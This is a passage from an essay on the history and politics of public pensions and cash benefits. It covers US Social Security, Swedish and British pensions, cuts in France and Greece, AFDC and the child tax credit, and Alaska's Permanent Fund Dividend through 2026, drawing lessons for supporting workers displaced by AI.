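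The 1935 law covered only workers in commerce and industry, about half of all workers. It excluded government employees, the self-employed, charity staff, farm workers and domestic servants. Historians disagree about why it left out the last two groups. In the 1930 census, 65 percent of Black workers were in agriculture or in domestic and personal service, compared with 27 percent of white workers. Scholars including Linda Gordon and Robert Lieberman have argued that Southern Democrats insisted on the exclusion for racial reasons, and Gordon stresses their wish to keep Black workers in badly paid jobs.

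DeWitt (2010), in *The Decision to Exclude Agricultural and Domestic Workers*, instead traces the idea of excluding farm and domestic workers to staff experts at the Committee on Economic Security. They thought it would be too difficult to collect contributions from scattered farms and households that kept no payroll records. The cabinet members on the committee overruled them and sent Congress a bill that included both groups. But in February 1935 Treasury Secretary Henry Morgenthau, whose department would have to collect the tax, unexpectedly asked the House Ways and Means Committee to exclude them. The committee agreed almost without dissent. Only 4 of its 18 members came from the South, and about three quarters of the farm and domestic workers it excluded were white.

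DeWitt, a historian at the Social Security Administration, makes a strong case about who proposed excluding farm workers and servants. It is harder to establish why the committee accepted the exclusion so readily, because its members said little about it. Farm employers in every region wanted to avoid the tax. The administrative problem was real, but governments could overcome it. Britain had collected health insurance contributions from both groups since 1912, using stamps that employers bought and stuck on a card. But Britain also left both groups out of its unemployment insurance in 1920, though it had no comparable racial divide.

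Racial motives are better documented for the means-tested pensions in the same act than for the insurance exclusion. Some Southern senators feared that federal conditions on those pensions would lead to interference in how their states treated Black residents. Whatever the motives for the exclusion, it fell disproportionately on minorities, particularly in the South (Stoesz 2016, *The excluded*).

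### Expansion between 1939 and 1972

| Year | Main change to Social Security | Civilian workers covered |
|---|---|---|
| 1935 | Pension for retired workers from commerce and industry | 45 percent |
| 1939 | Benefits for wives, widows and children | 55 percent |
| 1950 | Farm and domestic workers with regular jobs, and most of the self-employed, brought in | 60 percent, then 83 percent by 1955 |
| 1972 | A 20 percent increase and automatic adjustment to prices | About 90 percent |

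The coverage figures are from DeWitt. The share covered rose between 1935 and 1939 without any extension of the law, probably because industrial employment was recovering.

The 1939 amendments turned a pension for individual workers into one for families. A retired man's wife and young children could each receive half as much as he did, and a widow could receive three quarters. A married man paid no more for this than a single man on the same wage. Congress also started monthly payments in 1940 instead of 1942 and raised benefits for people who retired in the program's early years, at the expense of single people and later retirees.

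For the next decade, Congress left Social Security benefits fixed while prices rose by about 70 percent, and it repeatedly canceled scheduled increases in the payroll tax. By 1950 more old people were receiving means-tested assistance than Social Security pensions, and the average assistance payment was higher. An observer that year could reasonably have predicted that means-tested assistance would remain the main form of public support for the old.

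Congress passed the 1950 amendments almost unanimously, according to Pogge's *After Fifteen Years*. The amendments extended coverage to ten million more workers and raised benefits by an average of 77 percent, which did little more than offset ten years of inflation. Robert Ball, who later ran the program, thought they had "really saved the concept of contributory social insurance". A 1954 law added another ten million people, including most of the farm workers not yet covered.

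Later benefit increases were easy to finance because wages were growing about 2 percent a year faster than prices. The program's actuaries assumed that wages would not grow at all, so revenue kept exceeding their forecasts and Congress could raise benefits without raising taxes to match. The 1972 increase was 20 percent, far above that year's inflation, and the larger checks arrived a month before the November elections.

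The same bill made benefits rise automatically with prices from 1975. Inflation would no longer erode pensions whenever Congress did nothing, and legislators who wanted to reduce their real value would have to vote to do so. The bill's formula overcompensated for inflation, and Congress corrected it in 1977.

### What Ida May Fuller paid and received

Ida May Fuller, a legal secretary from Vermont, received the first monthly Social Security check in January 1940. In almost three years under the program, she had paid $24.75 in tax on earnings of $2,475, and her employer had paid the same. The check was for $22.54, so by the third one she had received more than she and her employer had paid in. She lived to 100 and collected $22,888.92, according to DeWitt (1996) in *Research Notes & Special Studies by the Historian's Office*. According to Fox Business' *Meet Ida May Fuller*, she was a staunch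 Republican who said in 1970 that benefits should not rise further.

Fuller lived unusually long, but the program was also a good deal for people with ordinary lifespans. A woman of 65 could expect to live about 14 more years. Over that time, checks at the original $22.54 a month would have come to nearly $3,800, around 150 times what Fuller paid in taxes.

At first, younger workers could pay for these pensions with a small share of their wages, because so few people had qualified. In 1940 there were 159 covered workers for every person drawing benefits, so a pension worth 30 percent of the average wage would have cost each worker about 0.2 percent of wages. The same pension would have cost 1.8 percent in 1950, when there were 16.5 workers per recipient, and 8.1 percent in 1970, when there were 3.7.

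The first generation in a pay-as-you-go pension gains because it draws benefits after paying in for only a short time, or not at all. What later generations get depends on how fast total wages grow. Suppose 100 workers earning $100 each pay 10 percent of their wages to people who are already old. If there are 120 workers earning $150 each when those 100 retire, the same 10 percent brings in $1,800, and each retiree gets $18 for the $10 she paid. If there are only 80 workers earning $100 each, she gets $8. Even when wages grow, she might have earned more by investing her $10. But as long as the workforce and wages keep growing, politicians can offer generous terms to the first recipients and decent terms to the people paying for them.

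This start-up advantage would be hard to repeat for people displaced by AI. Social Security took decades to reach its full number of recipients, but displaced workers would need support as soon as they lost their jobs. If total wages were also shrinking, each group of contributors could expect to get back less than it had paid in.

### Sweden's flat pension

In 1913 Sweden's parliament passed a compulsory pension law that covered nearly the whole adult population from the start, including farmers, servants and housewives. Around half of Swedes lived off farming, and farmers saw little reason to help pay for a pension only for industrial workers. People contributed from age 16 according to their income and could draw a pension at 67.

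The contributions were small, however, and earned only tiny pensions. For decades, most of the money old people received came from a tax-financed supplement for those with low incomes. Nearly everyone in Sweden therefore belonged to the pension system long before it paid everyone a substantial pension.

In 1946 parliament replaced this arrangement with a flat pension of 1,000 kronor a year for a single person and 1,600 for a couple, starting in 1948. The single person's pension was roughly a fifth of a male industrial worker's pay. A retired factory owner and a retired farmhand got the same amount, whatever they had paid in. Some pensioners also received a means-tested housing supplement.

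Abolishing the means test in Sweden gave voters of every party something to gain. Peter Baldwin pointed out that it mainly benefited the better-off people whom the test had excluded. It also helped people of modest means, whom the test had penalized for having savings or a pension from an employer. A Social Democratic government introduced the reform, and people often credit the labor movement with it, but the Conservatives also supported a pension for everyone, and some leading Social Democrats at first preferred a cheaper version that kept an income test.

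General taxes paid for most of Sweden's universal pension, and individuals made a small contribution based on their taxable income. Office workers and skilled workers soon wanted pensions closer to their former pay, and in 1959 parliament voted by a margin of one to add an earnings-related pension financed by employers' contributions. Sweden's pension system thus came to rely much more on wages after it had become universal.

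### Britain's national insurance

Britain had paid means-tested pensions from taxes since 1909. A 1925 law added a contributory pension with no means test, which paid 10 shillings a week from age 65 to workers in the health insurance scheme. The new pension still left out many self-employed people and better-paid employees.

In December 1942, the economist William Beveridge published a government report proposing to merge Britain's various insurance schemes into one for the whole population. Everyone would pay the same contribution for the same benefit, enough to live on and no more. Skocpol describes the aim as a "national minimum". Beveridge disliked means tests because they reduced benefits for people who had saved. He also worried about the cost of paying full pensions to people who had contributed little, so he wanted to phase in full pensions over 20 years.

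Under the National Insurance Act of 1946, the Labour government elected in 1945 raised the contributory pension from 10 to 26 shillings a week that October for people already drawing it. This first generation of British pensioners gained without having paid anything extra. But many people who joined the insurance system late in life had to contribute for ten years, so they could not claim until 1958.

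Flat contributions made it difficult to raise the pension much further, because raising them much would have hurt the lowest paid. When the full scheme began in 1948, an employed man paid 4 shillings and 11 pence a week whatever he earned, which was about 6 percent of a £4 weekly wage but only 2.5 percent of a £10 one. By the early 1950s, roughly a fifth of pensioners also needed means-tested assistance, which Beveridge had expected to become much less important.

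### How the three routes compare

| Country | From first national law to near-universal pension | Years | Reliance on contributions from wages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sweden | 1913 to 1948 | 35 | Low: mostly general taxes, plus a small contribution on taxable income |
| Britain | 1908 to 1948 | 40 | High: flat contributions from workers and employers, plus money from general taxes |
| United States | 1935 to about 1970 | 35 | Almost complete: payroll taxes on workers and employers |

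All three countries kept their first programs cheap. Britain paid only the poor, the United States covered only some occupations, and Sweden included nearly everyone but paid most of them very little. Each later gave people who were already old, or close to retiring, more than their contributions had earned. This made the program valuable to voters quickly, while later workers bore much of the cost. The governments then brought in the people they had left out or dropped the means test. After that, they protected pensions against inflation, around 1950 in Sweden and in the mid-1970s in Britain and the United States.

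The timing was similar partly because all three countries completed these steps during or just before the long postwar boom, when employment and wages were rising. Three cases cannot show whether a country could do the same in a stagnant economy, or do it much faster in a rich one.

Of the three, only the Swedish flat pension was universal, going to nearly all old residents regardless of income or work history. Most Americans had to earn a pension through their own work or a spouse's, although in 1966 Congress granted a small one to some people over 72 who had never contributed. Skocpol argues that payroll taxes helped make Social Security popular because retired workers believed they had earned their benefits, even though current workers were paying for them. In 1972, old Americans who had never held a covered job, or been married to someone who had, could usually get help only by passing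 a means test.

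## Which benefits survived attempts to cut them, 1980–2026

Congress linked Social Security to prices in 1972, near the end of the postwar boom. After the 1973 oil shock, growth slowed, unemployment rose, and rich countries struggled to pay for the programs they had expanded during the boom. Margaret Thatcher became British prime minister in 1979 and Ronald Reagan became US president in 1981, both intending to shrink the welfare state. Paul Pierson compared their records in *Dismantling the Welfare State?* (1994) and found that both cut less than they wanted. Housing programs and unemployment insurance shrank considerably, but total social spending stayed at roughly the same share of national output in both countries.

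A steady share can hide cuts, because higher unemployment and a growing number of pensioners raise spending even if nobody's benefit improves. Pierson therefore also looked at rule changes that would take decades to have their full effect. Some of these changes were much larger than they first appeared.

### Why cutting is harder than expanding

Suppose a government takes $100 a month from a million pensioners and uses the money to cut taxes for 100 million people. Each pensioner loses $1,200 a year and each taxpayer gains $12. The pensioners will notice, but few taxpayers will change their vote over $12. Pierson (1996) points out in *The New Politics of the Welfare State* that people also tend to react more strongly to a loss than to a gain of the same size.

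Established programs also have organized defenders. AARP, an association for older Americans, was founded in 1958 and by the late 1980s had 28 million members and more than 100 staff working on legislation. Politicians who want cuts therefore try to avoid blame for them. They can phase in the cuts over decades, compensate some of the people who lose out, or persuade the other party to share responsibility.

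The strength of unions and left-wing parties does not explain which of these programs survived, though they had helped to build many of them. American unions were weaker than British ones, yet Social Security came through the 1980s in better condition than British state pensions. Thatcher had firmer control of her legislature than Reagan had of his, but Pierson thinks this was only a modest advantage, because British voters also knew exactly whom to blame. Two countries and a handful of episodes are too little evidence to tell how large the advantage was.

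### How Social Security made older Americans politically active

Older Americans were once the least politically active age group. By the early 1980s they were more likely than younger people to vote, give to campaigns and contact officials. In *How Social Security Encourages Older Americans to Be Active Citizens*, Andrea Campbell attributes much of this change to Social Security. Pensions gave older people an income, free time and a visible stake in government decisions, and gave parties and groups like AARP a reason to organize them.

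Older people also became healthier and better educated over those decades, which could have made them more active anyway. Campbell's stronger evidence compares richer and poorer people of the same age. Participation in American politics usually rises with income. But in 1992 the poorest two fifths of older Americans got over 80 percent of their income from Social Security, compared with 18 percent for the richest fifth. If self-interest matters, poorer pensioners should be more active than richer ones on Social Security issues.

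*Self-Interest, Social Security, and the Distinctive Participation Patterns of Senior Citizens* (Campbell 2002) uses a 1990 survey that asked people whether they had contacted an official to complain about Social Security payments in the past five years. The likelihood of having complained fell steadily as income rose. Voting and giving money with Social Security in mind were most common at middling incomes and less common among the rich.

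The sample had only 235 people aged 65 or over, and few had complained. Even at the lowest incomes, the estimated chance of having complained was only about 5 percent. The finding is therefore more reliable as evidence that the usual advantage of the rich disappears on this issue than as an estimate of how many poor pensioners complained.

### Paying for two pensions at once

Pay-as-you-go pensions have another protection, which would exist even if pensioners never voted. Suppose each worker earns $50,000 a year and pays 10 percent, or $5,000, to current retirees. If the government then requires workers to save for their own pensions instead, a 25-year-old must put $5,000 a year into an account. But her parents' generation paid for their own parents and expects a pension in return, and no fund exists to pay it. If she pays for that too, she gives up $10,000 a year and gets a pension from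 only half of it.

The government could borrow the second $5,000, which would pass the cost to later taxpayers, or cut existing pensions, which would pass it to her parents. Political scientists call this the double-payment problem. The cost shrinks as people with rights under the old system die, but that takes decades.

In 1985, Thatcher's government proposed abolishing SERPS, an earnings-related state pension that had begun in 1978. Workers and employers would have had to contribute to private pensions while still paying for people who had already retired. The Financial Times put the extra cost to employers at £1.5–2 billion a year. The main employers' organization and large insurers, normally the government's allies, joined the unions in opposing the plan, and ministers withdrew the proposal within months.

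The government then reduced SERPS without abolishing it. A 1986 law lowered benefits for people retiring after about 2000 and paid a bonus of 2 percent of earnings to many workers who moved to a private pension. By the end of 1990, four million people had set up personal pensions in place of SERPS. The projected cost of the scheme in 2021 fell from £16.4 billion to £7.1 billion. Pierson argues that this was possible because SERPS was new. Few people had earned much from it yet, so the government could afford to compensate them, and nobody depended on it for a monthly check.

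Social Security was 70 years old when President George W. Bush tried to privatize part of it in 2005. His plan would have let workers under 55 move up to 4 percentage points of the 12.4 percent payroll tax into personal accounts. The tax was already paying current pensioners, so the government would have had to borrow to replace the money, at a cost the administration estimated at about $750 billion over the first ten years. Republicans controlled both houses of Congress, but neither house voted on the plan.

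Bush promised that nothing would change for people aged 55 or over, yet many of them campaigned against the accounts. Narrow self-interest doesn't fully explain their opposition, unless they doubted the promise. The plan also lacked urgency because the program's trustees then expected its reserves to last until 2041.

### Open cuts and slow erosion

Reagan's first attempt to cut Social Security was very open. In May 1981 his administration proposed reducing the pension for people who retired at 62 from 80 to 55 percent of the full amount, starting the following January. People planning to retire within months would have lost nearly a third of what they expected. The Senate voted 96–0 against any "precipitous" or unfair cuts, and the proposal failed.

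Thatcher had made a much bigger change the year before with little opposition. Since 1973, Britain's basic pension had risen each year with wages or prices, whichever grew faster. From 1980 it rose only with prices. No pensioner's check shrank, and ministers could truthfully say they had protected its purchasing power. But by 1988 a married pensioner received £65.90 a week instead of the £79.90 the old rule would have given. The government actuary calculated that if wages grew 2 percent faster than prices for 40 years, the pension would be worth about half as much relative to earnings as in 1980.

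Pensioners in Britain had no equivalent of AARP to explain what losing the link with wages would cost them. Over about 30 years, the basic pension fell from roughly a quarter of average earnings to a sixth. In 2011 the government restored the link as part of the "triple lock", which raises the pension by earnings growth, inflation or 2.5 percent, whichever is highest. Like Australia's jobless benefit, the British pension had kept its purchasing power but fallen far behind wages, which would be weak protection for people with no other income.

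Congress cut Social Security in 1983, when the retirement fund was within months of being unable to pay full benefits. A bipartisan commission had negotiated most of the package, which combined tax increases with the changes below.

| Change in 1983 | Who felt it, and when | How it reduced benefits |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly increase for prices moved back six months | All pensioners, from 1983 | Each increase arrived half a year later |
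| Income tax on up to half of benefits | Better-off pensioners, from 1984 | The income limits of $25,000 for a single person and $32,000 for a couple do not rise with prices, so the tax reaches more people over time |
| Age for a full pension raised from 65 to 67 | People turning 62 between 2000 and 2022, in steps | Someone who retires at 62 now gets 70 percent of the full pension instead of 80 |

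Congress gave the people facing the later pension age at least 17 years' notice. Together, the changes were large. Pierson cites projections that a low earner retiring at 65 would get 51 percent of former pay in 2030, down from 63.8 percent in 1985, and an average earner would get 35.8 percent, down from 40.9 percent.

Social Security cuts failed in 1981 but passed in 1983 because the trust fund was nearly empty. If Congress had done nothing, checks would have been late or short, so both parties had more to fear from inaction than from a shared cut. Later attempts failed without that threat. In 1985 Senate Republicans passed a one-year freeze on benefit increases by a single vote, and Reagan then withdrew his support. After the stock market crash of 1987, he offered to negotiate over every part of the budget except Social Security.

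### France since 2023 and Greece after 2010

In 2023 President Emmanuel Macron's government enacted a law raising France's minimum pension age from 62 to 64, in steps of three months per birth year. The government faced huge protests and used a constitutional procedure to avoid a final vote in the National Assembly. The opposition kept demanding repeal, and in October 2025 a new prime minister, Sébastien Lecornu, offered to suspend the reform so that the Socialists would not vote him out of office.

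The suspension took effect on 1 September 2026, according to MoneyVox's *Retraites* (2026). The head of the main state pension fund expected almost 70,000 extra people to retire during the year as a result, and RTL's *70.000 néo-retraités supplémentaires* (2026) puts the additional cost at €3.3 billion.

That November the French Senate considered three ways of saving money on pensions. It voted to restore the increase in the retirement age to 64 (Public Sénat, *Le Sénat rétablit la réforme de la retraite à 64 ans*, 2026). But it unanimously refused to let pensions above €1,260 a month fall behind inflation, which would have saved €5.5 billion according to 24matins' *Retraites* (2026). It also kept a 10 percent tax allowance for pensioners but lowered the maximum to €1,000 (Jacquot, *Budget 2027*, 2026). That would reduce the allowance on pensions above €10,000 a year, so many pensioners who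 pay income tax would lose part of it.

The senators protected current retirees' pensions, while asking younger people to wait longer to retire and recovering some money through a less visible tax change. Pierson's theory would predict this, although fear of voters can explain it only indirectly, because local officials elect French senators. The Assembly had already rejected the budget bill, according to Public Sénat's *Budget de la Sécu* (2026), so the Senate's vote did not settle the pension age.

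Greece is the clearest case of open cuts to the pensions of people already retired. From 2010 it could not borrow on the markets and depended on loans from other eurozone governments and the International Monetary Fund, which demanded budget savings. Greek pensioners had received 14 monthly payments a year. Parliament reduced the two extra payments in 2010 and abolished them from 2013, which cut annual pensions by a seventh. It also cut larger pensions several times and raised the normal pension age to 67.

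Greek voters punished the politicians who cut pensions. The Socialist party, which signed the first loan agreement, fell from 44 percent of the vote in 2009 to under 5 percent in January 2015. But its successors needed the same lenders and kept cutting. In December 2018, four months after the last loan program ended, parliament canceled a further pension cut due to take effect in January.

Greek pensioners were numerous, organized and angry, but the government still cut their pensions because it had run out of ways to pay them. Despite the cuts, pension spending rose as a share of GDP during the worst years because the economy shrank by about a quarter. Political support can't remove a shortage of money, though it can determine who bears it.

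### Family benefits that lost

The Social Security Act of 1935 also created the American cash aid program for poor families with children, later called Aid to Families with Dependent Children (AFDC). AFDC was an entitlement, but each state set its own benefits and most did not raise them with prices. The maximum benefit in a typical state lost nearly half its real value between 1970 and the mid-1990s. In 1996 Congress and President Bill Clinton abolished the entitlement. Its replacement gives states a fixed sum, requires many parents to work and generally limits a family to five years of federally funded aid. Inflation has since halved the value of the fixed sum. In 1996, 68 of every 100 poor families with children got cash aid, compared with 21 in 2020.

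AFDC did little to create voters who would defend it. About two thirds of its recipients were children. According to research reviewed in *Policy Makes Mass Politics* (Campbell 2012), caseworkers had so much control over payments that many of the parents came to see government in general as arbitrary. They took part in politics even less than other people with equally low incomes. The 1996 law imposed the work rules the public had wanted, but surveys found no improvement afterward in attitudes toward the program or its recipients.

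The child tax credit of 2021 had a much broader reach, with nearly nine in ten children qualifying. For one year, Congress raised the credit from $2,000 per child to $3,000, or $3,600 for children under six, and paid the full amount to parents with no earnings, who had previously received nothing. Most families received half the money in monthly payments from July to December. The Census Bureau's broader measure of child poverty fell to 5.2 percent in 2021, then rose to 12.4 percent in 2022 after the expanded credit and other pandemic aid had ended.

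The short duration hurt the expanded credit. Six monthly payments gave families little time to organize around it, and because the law had an end date, nobody had to vote to take the money away. Supporters needed every Democrat in the Senate to extend it, and Joe Manchin of West Virginia refused, partly because he wanted to require parents to work. Supplements to unemployment benefits lapsed the same year. But a short duration cannot explain the end of AFDC, which had lasted six decades.

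Means testing alone does not explain which benefits were cut, either. Congress greatly enlarged the Earned Income Tax Credit in 1993, and Medicaid, which provides health insurance to people with low incomes, remained an entitlement when AFDC ended. Unlike those two programs, AFDC and the 2021 credit both paid cash to working-age parents who had no earnings. Congress has since raised the ordinary child tax credit to $2,200 and linked it to prices, but parents without earnings still get nothing from it.

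This is probably the most discouraging precedent for people displaced by AI, since they too would be working-age adults without earnings. The public might view them more favorably, particularly if many had long careers and voters knew that jobs were scarce. In 2020 few people objected at first to large payments for workers who had plainly lost their jobs through no fault of their own.

### Do universal benefits last longer?

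Pierson concluded from Britain and the United States in the 1980s that universal programs do not reliably survive cuts better than means-tested ones. In both countries, some programs of each type suffered and others did not. He suggested several reasons. Governments looking for large savings have to cut large programs, which usually serve the middle class. Conservatives object more to subsidizing people who could provide for themselves than to helping the poor. Cutting poverty programs also makes a government look unfair and saves very little money.

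Broad coverage did not protect Britain's Child Benefit from cuts after 2010. It went to nearly every family, and the state pension went to nearly every old person. Governments raised the pension under the triple lock but froze Child Benefit for most of the decade and, from 2013, took it back through the tax system from families with a high earner. Parents draw the benefit for a limited time, and older people vote more. Alaska's legislators have also reduced a dividend that goes to almost every resident.

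Some means-tested programs do mobilize their recipients, but those recipients may not support the politicians who created the benefit. *Electoral Effects of Social Policy* found that means-tested old-age assistance in the 1930s brought more elderly Republicans to the polls, which hurt Roosevelt in Republican-leaning counties.

The common belief that universal programs survive cuts better than programs for the poor still has some support. In July 2025 Congress made deep cuts to Medicaid and food assistance for the poor, and the same law gave people over 65 an additional tax deduction. But how widely a program covers people seems to matter less than how much they would lose from a cut and whether they could foresee the loss.

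### Social Security's next deadline

Social Security is again nearing a point where benefits will be cut if Congress does nothing. Its retirement fund can pay full benefits only until the fourth quarter of 2032, according to The Fiscal Times' *Social Security Trust Fund Depletion Date Moved Up to 2032* (2026). After that, the law limits payments to the money coming in. The Social Security Trustees' *2026 OASDI Trustees Report* (2026) estimates that this income would cover 78 percent of retirement and survivors' benefits, an automatic cut of 22 percent. Someone due $2,000 a month would get $1,560.

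Congress could delay the cut by combining the retirement fund with the better-funded disability fund. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Social Security* (2026), the combined reserves would last until 2034, after which income would cover 83 percent of benefits, falling to 65 percent by 2100. In 2025 the two funds together paid out $160 billion more than they received.

The Social Security Trustees project a 75-year shortfall of 4.42 percent of taxable wages. Closing it with payroll taxes alone would require immediately raising the combined rate from 12.4 to about 17 percent. According to the Committee for a Responsible Federal Budget's *Analysis of the 2026 Social Security Trustees' Report* (2026), this is the largest shortfall in nearly half a century, 2.3 times the one projected in 2010. It has grown since the previous year's report mainly because the trustees now expect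 women to have an average of 1.75 children instead of 1.9, which means fewer future workers per pensioner. The 2025 deduction for people over 65 also widened the shortfall slightly by reducing the tax they pay on their benefits.

The trustees also assumed faster growth in real earnings than before, which improved the forecast a little. The reserves would last longer if AI raised wages and run out sooner if it displaced many workers. In 1983 Congress acted only a few months before the money would have run out. The senators elected in November 2026 would next face voters in November 2032, the quarter when the cut is due.

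## Alaska's oil dividend, 1969–2026

Alaska pays its dividend from investments that the state bought with oil revenue, so unlike Social Security, the dividend does not depend on taxing workers. It is popular, and the state has paid it every year since 1982, but in 2025 legislators set it at about a quarter of the amount under the formula in state law.

### The lease sale and the fund

In the winter of 1967–68, oil companies found North America's largest oilfield under state-owned land at Prudhoe Bay, on Alaska's Arctic coast. In September 1969 the state auctioned drilling rights in the area for about $900 million. Its budget that year was $124 million, according to the U.S. Supreme Court in *Zobel v. Williams* (1982). By the time the pipeline to carry the oil south opened in 1977, the state had spent the $900 million on schools, roads, aid to towns and other services. Some of this spending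 met real needs in a young state, but many residents thought legislators had wasted the money. Jones and Marinescu (2022), in *The Labor Market Impacts of Universal and Permanent Cash Transfers*, cite the speed of the spending as one reason voters wanted a savings fund.

In 1976 voters amended the state constitution to create the Alaska Permanent Fund. The state must deposit at least 25 percent of its mineral royalties and lease payments, and legislators cannot spend this principal without another amendment. The requirement does not cover taxes on oil companies, so the deposits came to only about a tenth of the state's oil revenue, according to *The Alaska Permanent Fund Dividend* (Goldsmith 2010). The amendment let legislators use the fund's investment income as they liked.

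Governor Jay Hammond had been a commercial fisherman in a small village and had watched most of the income from Alaska's fish go to people from elsewhere. When oil prices jumped in 1979, he saw the new revenue going to construction firms, state employees and people with cheap state loans. He wanted a cash payment that would give everyone a share and give residents a reason to guard the fund, since raiding it would reduce every voter's check. He was deliberately trying to create policy feedback. Within a year or two, politicians regarded the fund as untouchable, according to the Anchorage Daily News article *Is Alaska's dividend a good model for the world* (2018).

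Hammond's first plan, which the legislature passed in 1980, would have paid each adult $50 for every year of residence since Alaska became a state in 1959. Someone who had lived there since statehood would have received $1,050, and someone with one year of residence $50. Hammond hoped this would persuade people to stay. The state's lawyers also argued that it would make residents less likely to press for risky investments with quick returns. Residents might do so if they expected to share the income equally with a much larger population in twenty years, because their own shares would be larger now than later.

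Two residents who had moved to Alaska in 1978, Ron and Patricia Zobel, sued, and in June 1982 the US Supreme Court ruled in their favor by 8 to 1. The justices reasoned that paying people for years before 1980 could not influence whether they stayed or how carefully they watched the fund. They also held that a state may not divide its citizens into permanent classes to reward past contributions. (One Alaskan legislator had already pointed out that newcomers built the pipeline.)

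The legislature instead adopted an equal payment for adults and children, and the first checks that year were for $1,000. Two newcomers' successful lawsuit is largely why Alaska has the program that supporters of a basic income cite most often.

### How the formula works

The formula, which is still in state law, has three steps:

1. Add up the fund's net income over the last five fiscal years and take 21 percent of it.
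2. Transfer half of that amount to a separate account for dividends.
3. Subtract administrative and related costs, and divide the rest by the number of eligible residents.

Net income includes investment gains only once the fund has sold the asset. An average year's income is 20 percent of the five-year total, so residents get a little over half of what the fund earns in an average year. Using five years of income reduces the effect of stock market swings on the dividend but does not eliminate it. The dividend rose 49 percent in 2007 and fell 37 percent in 2009.

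In the five fiscal years to June 2016, the fund earned about $13 billion. Twenty-one percent of that is about $2.72 billion, and half of that amount is $1.36 billion. After costs, about 640,000 recipients would each have received a little over $2,000.

To qualify for the dividend, people must have lived in Alaska for at least a full calendar year and intend to stay. The state excludes people who were in prison for a felony during that year but includes permanent residents who are not US citizens. In 2025, just over 600,000 of about 740,000 residents, or roughly four in five, were due to receive a dividend.

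### The 2016 veto and the change in the law

By the late 1990s, low oil prices had left the state short of money. In September 1999 legislators held an advisory vote on using some of the fund's earnings, after paying dividends, to help balance the budget. About 83 percent of voters said no, and few politicians wanted to raise the subject for years afterward. Goldsmith wrote in 2010 that no legislator would suggest reducing the dividend "for fear of losing the next and all subsequent elections". He also noted that only its popularity protected the dividend, because the constitution protected the fund's principal but not the payment.

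That guarantee lasted another six years. Oil prices collapsed between 2014 and early 2016. The state had abolished its income tax in 1980 and had no sales tax, and it faced a gap of around $3 billion in its next budget. The legislature approved $1.36 billion for dividends, the full amount under the formula. In June 2016 Governor Bill Walker vetoed part of this, leaving $696 million, and residents received $1,022 each. Legislators could have overridden the veto with a three-quarters majority, but they met that July without voting on an override.

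Senator Bill Wielechowski and two former legislators sued, arguing that the 1976 amendment let the legislature permanently commit the fund's income to dividends under the formula, without a yearly vote or the risk of a veto. The constitution's framers had banned earmarking state revenue because they wanted legislators to reconsider every use of it. The amendment made an exception for money going into the fund, but the Alaska Supreme Court unanimously held in *Wielechowski v. State of Alaska* (2017) that it made none for income coming out. The dividend therefore "must compete for annual legislative funding just as other state programs".

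Legislators had voted on the transfer every year since 1982. For 34 years the dividend looked like an entitlement because they always approved the formula amount. But residents never had a legal right to it, and no dividend is paid unless the legislature approves one.

In 2018 the legislature began using the fund's earnings to pay for public services as well. A new law limited yearly withdrawals to 5.25 percent of the fund's average value over five earlier years, falling to 5 percent from mid-2021. This limit keeps legislators from draining the fund in a bad year, as long as they obey it, though they could repeal it. But the law did not specify how to split the withdrawal between dividends and services, and it left the old dividend formula in place. Legislators have argued over the split every year since.

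Voters objected to the smaller checks. Mike Dunleavy, a Republican, won the governorship in 2018 after promising to restore the formula and pay residents what they had missed. Walker had ended his campaign for re-election a few weeks before the vote. In 2019 Dunleavy tried to fund larger dividends with deep budget cuts, including to the state university, but reversed many of them after opponents began a campaign to recall him. Many Alaskans evidently wanted the full dividend without the cuts needed to pay for it.

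### Payments from 2022 to 2026

| Year | Paid to each person | Energy relief included | Largest amount seriously proposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | $3,284 | $662 | About $5,500, by the state Senate |
| 2023 | $1,312 | None | About $3,900, by the governor |
| 2024 | $1,702 | $298 | More than $3,000, by the governor |
| 2025 | $1,000 | None | About $3,900, by the governor |
| 2026 | $1,200 | $200 | About $3,800, by a House committee |

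The 2022 payment was a record in dollars, helped by high oil prices after Russia invaded Ukraine. In 2023 the legislature's two chambers deadlocked and needed a one-day special session to agree on less than half that amount, according to Larson's *This year's official Permanent Fund dividend*. The 2023 and 2024 budgets put about three quarters of the money available from the fund into state services and a quarter into dividends, the Juneau Empire reports in *This year's Permanent Fund Dividend is $1,702*. In April 2024 the state House rejected a constitutional amendment that would have guaranteed the dividend.

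The governor's first budget for 2025 included a $3,900 dividend and a $2.1 billion deficit. Legislators settled on a $1,000 dividend and a budget with a surplus of about $55 million, according to Alaska Public Media's *Alaska Legislature finalizes $1,000 PFD; vote expected as soon as Tuesday* (2025). The old formula would have produced a payment of about $3,800, according to Bohrer's *Alaskans get money every year from the state's oil wealth fund* (2025).

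In spring 2026 the war with Iran raised oil prices, and Alaska's revenue forecast rose by more than half a billion dollars. On April 1 the House Finance Committee put a dividend of about $3,800 into the budget. Paying it would have required taking nearly $1.5 billion from a $3 billion reserve, which needed a three-quarters vote in both chambers. The full House cut the dividend to about $1,500, which would have cost about $1 billion, or 15 percent of the state's general-purpose money. It also added $148 million for schools, according to KMXT's *Alaska House passes budget with $1,500 Permanent Fund dividend* (2026).

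Senate leaders refused to go above $1,000. Bert Stedman, a Republican who helps run the Senate's finance committee, said that schools were "literally falling apart" and asked whether people would rather have a school or large dividend checks (KMXT, *Alaska Senate leaders still aiming for $1,000 dividend despite high oil prices*, 2026). The Senate largely prevailed, and that September the Alaska Permanent Fund Dividend Division (2026) announced a payment of $1,200, including $200 of energy relief. The extra $200 cost almost $120 million, since nearly 600,000 people were to receive it (Newsroom America, *Alaska to Pay Nearly 600,000 Residents $1,000 PFD Plus $200 Energy Relief*, 2026). Schools were due to get about the same amount, $115 million, from the year's additional oil revenue (Smith, *Alaska schools set to receive $115M in war-driven oil revenue bonus*, 2026).

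Excluding the energy relief, residents received $1,000 in both 2025 and 2026, the same amount as in 1982, although prices had roughly tripled since then. Measured by purchasing power, the dividend has not been durable.

### Why the fund grew while the dividend shrank

The fund has done very well. According to Alaska News' *Permanent Fund sends $3.8 billion to the state* (2026), it was worth $91.9 billion in mid-2026 and had provided $3.8 billion over the previous twelve months, about two thirds of the revenue that legislators could spend freely. The 2025 dividend took roughly a sixth of that $3.8 billion, and a dividend of $3,800 a person would have taken about 60 percent.

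Hammond's idea that the dividend would protect the fund therefore looks largely right, though nobody can know what would have happened without it. Goldsmith estimated that if the state had reinvested everything the fund earned, the fund would have held about twice as much by 2010, but he doubted that politicians could have left so much money alone.

The constitution also doesn't protect the principal from inflation, which reduces its real value unless legislators add to it from earnings. Alaska News' *The Permanent Fund earned $8.2 billion* (2026) reports that they had added nothing for this purpose for two years in a row.

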